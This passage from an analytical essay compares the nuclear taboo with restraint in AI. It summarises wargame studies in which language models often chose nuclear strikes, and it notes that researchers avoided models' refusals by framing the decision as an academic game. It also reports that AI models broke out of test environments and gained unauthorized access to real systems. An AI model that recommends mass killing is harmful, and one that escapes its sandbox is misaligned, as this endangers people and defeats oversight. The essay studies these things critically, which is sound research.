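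The first scenario involved nuclear first use in response to an Iranian chemical attack. Participants who learned that the public favoured a strike were significantly more likely to support one and to expect their country to carry it out. In the second, North Korea had already used a nuclear weapon. Public support influenced British government employees but had no statistically significant effect on American government employees or British parliamentarians. In the third, a conflict between India and Pakistan, participants found India's nuclear threats more credible if the Indian public strongly supported them.

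The Iranian scenario resembles the decision George H. W. Bush faced before the Gulf War, when he privately ruled out a nuclear response to Iraqi gas. The experiment suggests that advisers in that position would find it easier to recommend a nuclear strike if they knew voters wanted one. This makes the surveys of ordinary citizens more relevant to real decisions, because a tolerant public could persuade some hesitant officials as well as fail to restrain a leader.

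Public support could have this effect by lowering the social penalty S. Participants may also have thought that officials in a democracy should respect voters' wishes, a norm that would compete with the nuclear taboo. Either way, the experiment supports Schwartz's warning that evidence of public tolerance could weaken leaders' restraint.

However, the participants were legislators and government employees, not presidents or prime ministers, and they read a clear statement of what the public wanted. A leader in a real crisis would have little time to weigh conflicting polls, protests and allies' views. Public support seems to make nuclear use more acceptable to officials without making it acceptable to all of them.

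### Three language models in a nuclear crisis

Researchers have begun to run simulated crises with language models, which are computer programs trained on large amounts of text to produce text. Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have said in some form that humans will remain in control of the use of nuclear weapons. Models could still influence a decision by drafting the assessments and options that leaders read.

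In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear superpowers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21.

On every turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. They chose from a scale of 30 actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. Nuclear-level actions carried a 5 to 15 per cent risk of an accident that moved the action one to three steps up the scale.

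In 20 of the 21 games (95 per cent), at least one side crossed the threshold that Payne calls tactical nuclear use. In the other game, two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns and went no further than announcing that nuclear weapons were under consideration. Claude crossed the threshold in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent.

These figures may somewhat overstate how often the models deliberately used nuclear weapons. Payne counted every action at or above a certain level, including two that are threats against cities rather than explosions. Accidents may also have raised some models' actions to that level. GPT-5.2 reached all-out nuclear war twice, both times because an accident escalated a lesser action. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

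GPT-5.2 crossed the threshold in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with one. In its written reasoning, it still limited nuclear strikes to military targets and avoided "population centers". This restraint resembles the norm of noncombatant immunity more than a nuclear taboo. Gemini, by contrast, threatened to attack the other side's population centres.

In about 650 decisions, no model chose any of the eight options for yielding, which ranged from a symbolic gesture to surrender. The American government in Vietnam and the Soviet government in Afghanistan accepted defeat, so Payne's models differed from them in more than their willingness to use nuclear weapons.

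### How the rules rewarded escalation

Payne concludes that the nuclear taboo was "no impediment" to escalation by the models. But the rules of his game penalized restraint. The side that took the more extreme action generally gained territory in proportion to the difference between the two actions' numerical values, and a large enough lead won the game. A model that used only conventional weapons would usually lose ground to one that used nuclear weapons. The models did not see the numerical values, but they saw the results of each turn.

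Another rule gave them a reason to use a small nuclear weapon first. Threatening to destroy cities had much less effect on territory until one side had used a nuclear weapon. Payne based this rule on the idea that a state's threats are more credible once it has used one. The rule also assumes that using nuclear weapons brings bargaining power, whereas Dulles had worried that it would damage America's reputation.

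Nuclear use destroyed much of both sides' armed forces, but the score did not include dead civilians, protests or lost alliances. In one scenario, the allies' only role was to desert a leader who backed down. This reversed the pressure Eisenhower had felt from allies over Korea, so S in the formula became a reason to escalate.

Some instructions were even more direct. According to one scenario, survival required "decisive nuclear action". According to another, "the nuclear taboo exists for good reason", but all options had to be considered when the alternative was national annihilation.

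Payne disputes the suggestion that Cold War cues drove the results, noting that the three models behaved very differently in the same situations. This is good evidence that the models have different tendencies, but it does not show that they would have used nuclear weapons as often under other rules, because all three played under rules that rewarded escalation.

### A launch with no retaliation

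*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested models in a crisis where the enemy could not retaliate. On 1 March 2026, Touchent had nine models advise Alpha, a fictional country competing with Beta for a resource called oranium. Only Alpha had nuclear weapons, and it had already armed them. Touchent fixed the first nine rounds in advance, and each model chose one action in the tenth and last round, from 0 (pass) to 10 (a nuclear launch that would eliminate Beta).

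According to the prompt, Alpha's leaders "expect" the adviser to win. The prompt did not mention civilians or ethics. Touchent tested three situations, in which Alpha was losing badly, tied or far ahead. The table gives the results for the last, in which Alpha had 55 per cent of the oranium and Beta had 10 per cent. Each figure is based on about 30 runs.

| Model | English | Japanese | French | Portuguese |
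|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 0% | 0% | 17% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 53% | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini Flash 3 | 79% | 85% | 68% | 82% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 100% | 100% | 97% | 100% |
| Qwen3-Max | 100% | 97% | 100% | 97% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 87% | 100% | 97% |

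Alpha did not need to launch in this situation. Beta could not go above level 8, and a country gained oranium only by choosing a higher level than its opponent. Alpha could therefore guarantee victory by choosing level 8, a full-scale conventional war. In the formula, G was close to zero and p was zero, so even a small moral objection should have prevented a launch. Four of the models still launched in every English run.

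In English, Claude Opus 4.6 never launched when Alpha was ahead or tied, but it launched in 90 per cent of runs when Alpha would otherwise lose. This pattern is closer to Paul's tradition of non-use than to a strict taboo. In Japanese, its launch rate in the losing situation fell to 43 per cent. In one Japanese run without a launch, it wrote that launching would bring certain victory but cross a moral line, and that Alpha accepted defeat.

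Touchent also varied the language of the prompt and the language of the reasoning separately, using Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the situation in which Alpha was ahead. With an English prompt, the launch rate was 93 per cent when he told the model to reason in English and 37 per cent when he told it to reason in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt, the rates were 80 and 7 per cent. The language of the reasoning mattered more than the language of the prompt. But adding the seemingly neutral instruction to reason in English had raised the launch rate for the English prompt from 40 to 93 per cent, a larger effect than most of the differences between languages.

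Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 English runs in which its answer included moral or humanitarian words, and in 11 of the 17 in which it did not. Touchent notes that this does not prove the moral reasoning caused the restraint, since the model produced its reasoning and its decision together. He also chose the list of moral words after reading the answers.

### Recommendations without a contest

In August 2026, researchers at the Center for Strategic and International Studies and the AI company Scale AI published *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models on 151 scenarios without declaring a winner. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, a model advised a real nuclear-armed state and chose among no escalation, threatening or using conventional force, and threatening or using nuclear force. Eight models answered each question five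 times, with the options in random order.

The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8 to 23 per cent of their answers about escalation, and nearly all of these were threats. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended nuclear use most often, but only 1.9 per cent of the time. It was also the model that most often recommended no escalation.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, which makes a rough comparison possible.

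| Study | Could the opponent retaliate? | What the model had to do | Nuclear use by GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payne | Yes | Prevail in a crisis scored by territory | 64% of games |
| Touchent, Alpha ahead, English | No | Make sure Alpha wins | 100% of runs |
| Jensen and colleagues | Depended on the scenario | Recommend a course of action | At most 1.9% of answers |

Some of the difference between the first and last rows arises because Payne's games lasted 16 turns on average, giving models more chances to use nuclear weapons. A model with an independent 1.9 per cent chance of using them on each turn would do so in about 26 per cent of 16-turn games, still far below 64 per cent. The crises also differed, and many of the benchmark's scenarios may have offered less reason to use nuclear weapons. Even so, the comparison shows that a model's record in one game is a poor guide to its advice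 in another setting.

Jensen and colleagues also tested framing by adding sentences that described the state's survival as in danger and mentioned a nuclear strike as a possible response. These additions increased the share of nuclear threats and use for three of the eight models. Seven of the eight chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea.

The answers were also unstable. All five runs gave the same answer to only 43 per cent of the escalation questions, so a single answer reveals little about how a model usually responds. This instability is still compatible with a firm prohibition on nuclear use, because a model could vary between conventional options and never recommend the bomb.

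The models in these studies date from 2025 or early 2026, and their developers have since replaced many of them, so the results may not reflect how current systems behave.

### Whether restraint needs fear or memory

Payne suggests that the taboo may depend partly on fear and on images of Hiroshima, and that models may not share it because they do not feel horror. He also considers the possibility that the human taboo is weak and has survived only because no crisis has tested it hard enough.

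Differences in training are a more likely reason for the models' different launch rates than lack of fear. The rates ranged from 0 to 100 per cent across the nine models in Touchent's study, all in the same situation. If no language model feels fear or remembers Hiroshima, that lack was common to all nine and cannot explain the variation. It could still explain why launches were so common overall, but Claude Opus shows that a model can refrain from launching even when nobody can retaliate.

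Models may instead acquire something like a norm from human writing. Touchent proposes that Japanese vocabulary preserves the memory of the bombings, for example in a prefix for people and objects exposed to the atomic bomb. This is plausible, especially since Japanese was the only language that greatly reduced Sonnet's launches when the two sides were tied. But when Alpha was ahead, French also reduced them to zero, and French has no comparable history. Hiroshima appeared by name in Japanese only once in 8,646 pieces of reasoning. One of the Claude models translated the prompts, so differences in wording may also have contributed.

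The game format is a better-supported explanation for many of the launches. Touchent presented the decision as a move in an academic game because several models, particularly Claude Sonnet, refused to answer when he asked directly whether to launch a nuclear strike. In the game, which it was already winning, Sonnet launched in 40 per cent of runs. GPT-5.2 explained one of its launches partly by noting that the game set no penalty for it. That was correct under the rules, but it may be weak evidence of how the model would weigh real deaths.

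People also respond to a game's format. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021) describes games in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, where many of the staff had fled or lived through the Second World War. Players of more realistic political games showed restraint, while players of the mathematicians' abstract games were quick to launch nuclear weapons, even though they could feel fear and remembered Hiroshima.

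Michaels (2024) asks in *Politically unthinkable?* why nuclear use occurs in planners' scenarios but not in practice, and points to the politics that scenarios leave out. Unlike Pauly's officials, a model advising Alpha had no voters, allies or future relations to consider, so it had no reputation to lose. If the taboo works largely through other people's disapproval, as it seems to have done for Eisenhower and Nixon, a simulation without other people removes much of what makes the taboo effective.

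However, framing does not fully explain these results. DETEX was also designed to make nuclear use attractive, but its human players declined it. The instructions that led GPT-5.2 to launch did not lead Claude Opus to do so. Some players, human and artificial, evidently need much more pressure than others before they use nuclear weapons.

None of the three studies put officials through the same scenarios as the models. An earlier experiment compared models with national-security experts and found that the models could be more aggressive, but Jensen and colleagues note that its game had no nuclear options. A better test would give officials and models Touchent's scenario and change one element at a time, by mentioning Beta's civilians, replacing the instruction to win, or adding allies who would condemn a launch. If launches became rare once the prompt mentioned civilians, the original prompt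 had omitted the most important fact. If a model still launched in nearly every run, it would be reasonable to conclude that it had learned little of the norm.

The wording of a question also matters outside simulations. A staff officer who asks a model for the surest way to win a war may receive a nuclear option, even if the same model would refuse to discuss that option when asked directly whether to use the bomb.

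## Restraint among AI developers

Some of the people who build advanced artificial intelligence think it could kill everyone. They mainly fear superintelligence, meaning AI far better than humans at nearly all intellectual work, because people might be unable to control it. One optimistic argument is that self-interest should restrain AI developers, as it restrained the United States and the Soviet Union, because a developer who caused such a catastrophe would die in it. Developers would then need to be persuaded only that recklessness is dangerous, not that it is wrong.

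The nuclear record supports this argument only in part, because fear of destruction explains the non-use of nuclear weapons in Korea and Vietnam less well than it explains their non-use between the superpowers. If a norm was necessary to prevent their use in those wars, AI developers may also need one whenever the danger to themselves looks small.

AI developers may often see little danger to themselves in training a dangerous model. A US president who attacked the Soviet Union with nuclear weapons in the 1960s could expect deliberate retaliation within hours. Nobody retaliates against a company for training a dangerous model, and experts disagree about how likely an accident is. A company that pauses may also lose customers, staff and investors, whereas a government ordinarily gives up nothing by not using nuclear weapons.

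### Gain, added risk and loss

An example with invented figures shows when the shared downside is enough. Suppose a developer presses ahead with a dangerous system if

g > dL + S + M

where g is its private gain, d the risk of catastrophe that its own choice adds, and L what it would lose in the catastrophe. S and M are again the social penalty and the weight of its own moral refusal.

Suppose g is 10 and L is 500. If d is 0.01, dL is 5, which is less than g, so the developer goes ahead. A norm that adds 6 raises the total to 11, which is more than g, so the developer stops. If d is 0.03, dL is 15, and the developer stops even if nobody thinks the project is wrong.

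With these values, the shared downside alone is enough to restrain a developer when d is above 2 per cent. The norm lowers that threshold to 0.8 per cent, so it changes the decision only when d is between 0.8 and 2 per cent. A developer that put d at 0.1 per cent would go ahead despite both the danger and the norm.

Suppose that three such developers each add a 1 per cent risk. Each gains 10 by pressing ahead and adds only 5 to its own expected loss, so all three press ahead. Together they create a risk of about 3 per cent, and the resulting expected loss of about 15 each leaves them worse off than if they had all stopped. Purely selfish developers would therefore want an agreement that bound all of them, if somebody could enforce it, so a norm is not the only possible remedy.

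L covers only the developer's own losses. Losses to others affect the developer's decision only through the law, other people's disapproval or its own conscience.

### Rivals who will proceed anyway

The added risk d can be much lower than the chance that a system causes a catastrophe. Suppose that chance is 3 per cent, and that whoever builds the first such system determines the outcome. If nobody else would build one, d is 0.03 and the developer stops. Now suppose that only its belief about its rivals changes, and it thinks there is a two-thirds chance that one of them would build an equally dangerous system in its place. It would then estimate the risk at 2 per cent if it stops and 3 per cent if it continues, so d falls to 0.01 and it continues.

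The effect is stronger if the developer thinks it is more careful than its rivals. If the rival's system had a 6 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, stopping would leave a 4 per cent risk. Continuing would seem to reduce that risk by a percentage point, and dL would become a reason to build.

| What the developer believes | d | dL | S + M | Decision when g = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody else would build the system | 0.03 | 15 | 0 | Stops |
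| A rival probably would | 0.01 | 5 | 0 | Presses ahead |
| A rival probably would, and a norm exists | 0.01 | 5 | 6 | Stops |
| A less careful rival probably would, and a norm exists | −0.01 | −5 | 6 | Presses ahead |

AI executives do argue this way, according to *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* by Nate Soares (So8res, 2026), president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In his summary, they say they cannot stop the race but can run it more safely than the competition. *Anthropic dials back core safety commitments* (TBPN Digest, 2026) attributes a related argument to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Amodei reportedly prefers models from his own company, even less safe ones, to unsafe models controlled by authoritarian governments.

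This reasoning has some merit, but several companies can believe it at once, and at most one of them can be the safest. It also leaves out that a fast competitor gives its rivals a reason to hurry and take fewer precautions, which raises d again.

Leaders who considered using nuclear weapons seldom had the excuse that another country would use them otherwise. A president who decided not to bomb North Vietnam did not expect another country to bomb it instead. Developing AI is more like building the bomb, which the United States did partly for fear that Germany would build one first. The norm that developed afterwards condemned the use of nuclear weapons far more effectively than their possession. Restraint in developing AI would therefore resemble restraint in acquiring nuclear weapons, where the norm achieved least.

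### Threats between states

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) rely on deterrence. They argue that voluntary pauses by companies cannot change the race, because governments see AI as a route to military dominance. Rivals have a reason to sabotage a state's superintelligence project whether they expect it to fail or succeed, because a state that loses control of its AI endangers all the others, and one that keeps control may be able to dictate to them. Rivals could use covert cyberattacks or, at the extreme, bomb data centres.

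Hendrycks and his co-authors call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and they think it already exists. To keep it stable, they recommend that states make clear how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and let other states see some of what happens inside them.

The formula above leaves out the possible loss from sabotage. If the developer expected a 20 per cent chance of sabotage that would set it back by 30, the expected loss would be 6, the same as for the norm in the example. This loss has an advantage over the shared downside because it falls on whoever presses ahead, and a developer can't reduce it by pointing out that others would have done the same. It also restrains people who have no moral objection and people who don't believe that AI could escape control.

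But the threat works only if rivals can tell when a project has gone too far. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves list defining that threshold and monitoring other countries' projects among the problems that have no purely technical solution. Unlike a nuclear explosion, which is unmistakable, an AI project becomes more dangerous gradually, and a government might strike too early, too late or at the wrong building.

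Nuclear deterrence was also easier than sabotage would be, because it had to discourage states from using a weapon, not stop them from developing one. The United States and the Soviet Union built up enormous arsenals without attacking each other's weapons factories. American bombing in 2025 did not eliminate the nuclear programme of even a much weaker country, Iran. A government might reasonably doubt that a nuclear-armed rival would risk war over a data centre.

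Threats between states would do little to stop a race between two companies in the same country, unless their government restrained both. Deterrence might itself depend on a norm, as the American warning to Russia in 2022 may have. A threat to wreck an AI project would be more credible, and less likely to start a war, if most governments already thought such projects were illegitimate.

### Technologies that people left alone

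Korzekwa (2023) writes in *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* that norms have held back other valuable technologies. He draws on three case studies by Jeffrey Heninger, his colleague at the research group AI Impacts.

Solar geoengineering would cool the planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere. It might bring benefits worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth as much, but climate scientists and activists have effectively prevented even research into it. Italy banned nuclear power, and American safety rules made it about ten times as expensive to build. In human challenge trials, researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. Such trials might have brought covid vaccines forward by more than a month, yet nobody ran one until regulators had approved several vaccines tested in the usual way.

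Korzekwa thinks fear of fines does not fully explain this restraint. If Pfizer had broken the rules by infecting volunteers, he expects it would have lost its standing in medicine and perhaps gone out of business. S in the formula would have been enormous. He also notes that regulators get blamed for approving something harmful but receive little credit for approving something good, which gives them strong reason to be cautious.

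Stigma could restrain AI companies through the people they depend on. If building superintelligence became disreputable, programmers could take well-paid work elsewhere, investors could sell their shares, and suppliers could refuse contracts. Public disgust can also help bring about legal bans, as horror at poison gas did after the First World War. All this could happen even if some developers never came to believe the work was wrong.

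The main weakness of the three cases is that hardly anyone could have grown rich by breaking the norm. The benefits of a cooler planet would go to everyone, so no company stood to gain much. Korzekwa calls this the biggest reason to doubt that his cases show resistance to temptation, and he expects companies to capture the value of AI more easily. When he wrote, the world was investing roughly $100 billion a year in AI. In November 2026, Anthropic raised more than $81 billion in a single sale of shares.

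Norms of this kind can also break suddenly or forbid the wrong things. Scientists avoided writing about geoengineering until the prominent climate scientist Paul Crutzen published a paper on it in 2006, and within two years the number of papers rose more than twentyfold. Korzekwa thinks public support for today's strict nuclear safety rules is a grave mistake that has caused deaths. A crude norm against AI could similarly delay medical research while doing little about the most dangerous systems.

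### Lines, victims and disagreement

A norm against dangerous AI might fail because nobody could see when a developer had broken it. Korzekwa observes that an unauthorized nuclear power plant soon becomes obvious, while a data centre training a powerful AI may look the same as one updating a search engine. He adds that a taboo on geoengineering research worked when the field was small, whereas thousands of people have already built careers in AI. A norm that most developers obeyed also might not be enough, because a single AI system might endanger the whole world, whereas two nuclear plants produce only about twice as much waste as one.

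Survivors of Hiroshima and of nuclear tests campaigned against nuclear weapons. Opponents of nuclear power still cite Fukushima, and critics of challenge trials cite the Tuskegee study, in which American doctors left men with syphilis untreated. So far, warnings about loss of control over AI are less vivid. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) mentions systems that got round testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. These incidents worry specialists but have produced no victims whom the public would recognize, and the kind of catastrophe people fear most might leave no survivors to campaign.

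People also disagree about what the danger is. The French company Mistral, which publishes its models for anyone to adapt, received the lowest grade in a 2026 safety ranking. It replied, in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), that it is also risky to let a handful of companies decide behind closed doors what is safe for everyone. People who mainly fear runaway AI may want fewer companies to have powerful models than people who mainly fear concentrated power would.

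These are serious obstacles, though the nuclear norm also developed around a line that officials disputed. An AI norm need not define superintelligence. In medicine and nuclear power, as Korzekwa points out, people condemn those who break the safety rules, and regulators decide what the rules are. Developers could come to regard training a powerful model without outside approval as disgraceful, even if they disagreed about what the model might do. This solution requires a regulator that people trust and someone able to detect breaches.

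### Pauses, pledges and a resignation

The conduct of AI companies gives some evidence about which of these accounts is right. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic announced about a week apart that their models had broken out of test environments and gained unauthorized access to real computer systems. According to *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026), both companies said they were pausing some evaluations while they added monitoring and other safeguards.

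Self-interest can explain these pauses well. Each company's own model had caused the problem, so the company could not tell itself that a rival would have done the same harm anyway. Delaying some tests also sets a company back far less than delaying a new model. The optimistic argument seems to hold when a danger is visible and clearly traceable to a company's own actions.

Restraint has been weaker where competitors could take the business. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all once banned military applications and gradually reversed course between 2024 and 2026. For a time, these rivals had similar and fairly clear rules, but not a taboo. The change shows that a common policy among companies can disappear within two years. It doesn't prove that the companies acted out of self-interest rather than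 conscience, since some executives may have come to think that arming democracies is right.

Anthropic's February 2026 revision of its Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for handling the risks of more capable models, bears more directly on catastrophe. The company dropped commitments to pause regardless of what its competitors did. According to TBPN Digest, the company's reasons were competitive pressure and the lack of federal regulation. Atlas Daily's *Anthropic Rewrites Safety Pledge* says that Anthropic would race its rivals rather than delay risky AI. Both accounts are second-hand.

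These reasons closely match the formula. Competition means the company loses more by pausing, and without regulation nobody stops its rivals from continuing, which lowers d. The original commitment had looked more like an internalized norm because it did not depend on what others did. Abandoning it because of competition suggests that the company weighed restraint against other interests.

A morally serious company could have made the same choice as Anthropic if it believed that stopping alone would achieve almost nothing. But that argument was also convenient for Anthropic, which would sell shares nine months later. Unlike Eisenhower's complaints about the nuclear "tabu", Anthropic's reasons supported a choice it stood to profit from, so they are weaker evidence of what it believed.

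In July 2026, 1,171 people at leading AI companies, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and an Anthropic co-founder, Jared Kaplan, signed *Pacing the Frontier*. It warns that automating AI research could speed up progress beyond anyone's ability to control the results, and says that every company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. The signers asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing the whole field.

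The signatories asked for an arrangement under which selfish developers could stop racing without falling behind, like the agreement that would have helped the three developers in the example. They did not call racing wrong. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he had signed because the statement helped to establish "common knowledge" that coordination might be necessary. A convention of the kind Schelling described begins this way, when everyone knows what everyone else expects. However, signing required little, and a company can support slowing down in the future without doing so today.

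Jacob Coxon gave up more when he resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years of research there and at OpenAI. He wrote that the two companies were "gambling with our lives". More than 100 million people saw his posts overnight, and two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed.

Refusal to take part in something he thought wrong explains his resignation better than fear of dying does. One researcher's departure barely changes the risk, so by the logic of d he had almost no selfish reason to leave a sought-after job. Still, people resign for many reasons, and they can benefit from the publicity. If enough colleagues followed him, their moral objections would hurt the company, which needs their skills. By September both companies had already lost prominent staff over safety, but neither had dropped out of the AI race.

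### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026 President Macron hosted a meeting of governments and AI companies. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) sets out the meeting's declaration, which calls safe AI a "shared interest and common responsibility". The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) gives the first list of signers, with six governments and ten companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), from the next day, lists nine governments and nine companies. It adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, and no longer includes the Japanese company Sakana AI.

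The developers promised to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to support independent testing "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". They also promised to have mechanisms to shut models down, including during training and internal use, but the declaration does not specify when a developer must use them. In February Anthropic had withdrawn a promise to pause on its own, and in November it promised to keep the means of pausing.

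Stanciuc (2026) points out in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* that the declaration sets no common limits on risk. The French safety group CeSIA said it was too weak. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, though the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. A signer could therefore still expect powerful competitors to go ahead.

Self-interest explains much of the declaration. It presents outside testing as a way to earn trust and enable wider adoption, and clear liability rules as a way to give companies legal certainty. Someone could pursue both aims without thinking that reckless development is wrong. The declaration also lacks the moral force of the General Assembly's 1961 resolution against nuclear use.

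Yet its practical provisions could help a norm form. The signers agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to share information about serious incidents. If they do, companies will find it harder to insist that their own d is tiny, and outsiders can more easily agree on what counts as careless. The Dutch and French versions, but not the Canadian one, also list verification among the urgent needs. Verification matters even to a purely selfish developer, because such a developer will not stop unless it can check that others have stopped.

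### Calls for a prohibition

The clearest attempts to create a norm come mostly from outside the companies. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and controllably, and the public strongly supports it.

The proposed rule is not strictly a taboo, because it accepts that building superintelligence could one day be acceptable. It is closer to the rule against selling an untested drug. That may make it easier to defend, since people can support it without believing that superintelligence is evil, but it also lets a company argue that its own safety research has met the standard.

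A slightly earlier appeal, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, asked governments to agree on international limits. More than 300 prominent people, including 11 former heads of state and ministers, supported the appeal, which was launched during a session of the UN General Assembly. The dangers it lists range from engineered pandemics to mass unemployment. This breadth attracts support, but the appeal does not yet provide a line as simple as "no nuclear weapons".

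These appeals alone show that a campaign exists, but not that a norm restrains developers. The Stockholm petition of 1950 did not stop either superpower from building bombs. By September 2026 the demand had reached American politics. After Coxon resigned, Senator Bernie Sanders said he would introduce legislation to pause AI development and ban superintelligence. A law would change the decisions even of developers with no moral objection, if it also bound their rivals.

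### The statement against Anthropic

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety organized an attack on the company's reputation. *The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of racing to be first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control. It also says the company uses "safety branding" to attract investors, employees and the public, and has quietly weakened its pledges. According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the center cited the pause commitments Anthropic had dropped in February.

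The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) stigmatizes a single company. It calls Anthropic's pursuit of self-improving AI reckless and urges readers to "reject" the company's attempt to gain power. The organizers tried to impose a social penalty when investors and journalists were paying the most attention.

The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, which says that voluntary pauses cannot change the race. A person can consistently think that pausing alone is futile and still object when a company wins trust with a promise and then withdraws it. But if Hendrycks was right in 2025, shaming Anthropic into pausing would not stop its competitors.

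The signers also probably don't share a norm against building superintelligence. They include both Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to develop AI as fast as possible and presumably doesn't think this is wrong. The signers do share a disapproval of hypocrisy and of one company's growing power. Some run AI companies and could gain if Anthropic lost customers, much as the Soviet Union stood to gain from a ban on nuclear weapons. The Soviet case shows that selfish support for a norm doesn't prevent others from believing in it.

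Anthropic had answered such criticism in general terms before the statement appeared. Huamani reported in September that the company said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Its defenders can also argue that a careful company in the lead is better than a careless one. Soares, who signed the statement, says he has no confident answer to whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone if you think you can do so more safely than others. He insists only that anyone who takes on this responsibility must do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it. The norm is far from a taboo, since a leading critic leaves the central moral question open.

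Criticism of this kind could also backfire by leading rival companies to promise less about safety, since a company that makes no promises cannot be accused of breaking them. To avoid this, campaigners would have to condemn the same conduct in every company, including those that never claimed to be careful.

Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*, report that more than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November, and that Anthropic's share sale was the largest ever and valued the company at $1.5 trillion. The statement evidently did not stop investors from buying, but it appeared only a day before trading began, when many of them had probably already decided. A more informative test would be whether researchers start turning down jobs at companies that race towards self-improving AI, and whether large customers leave those companies.
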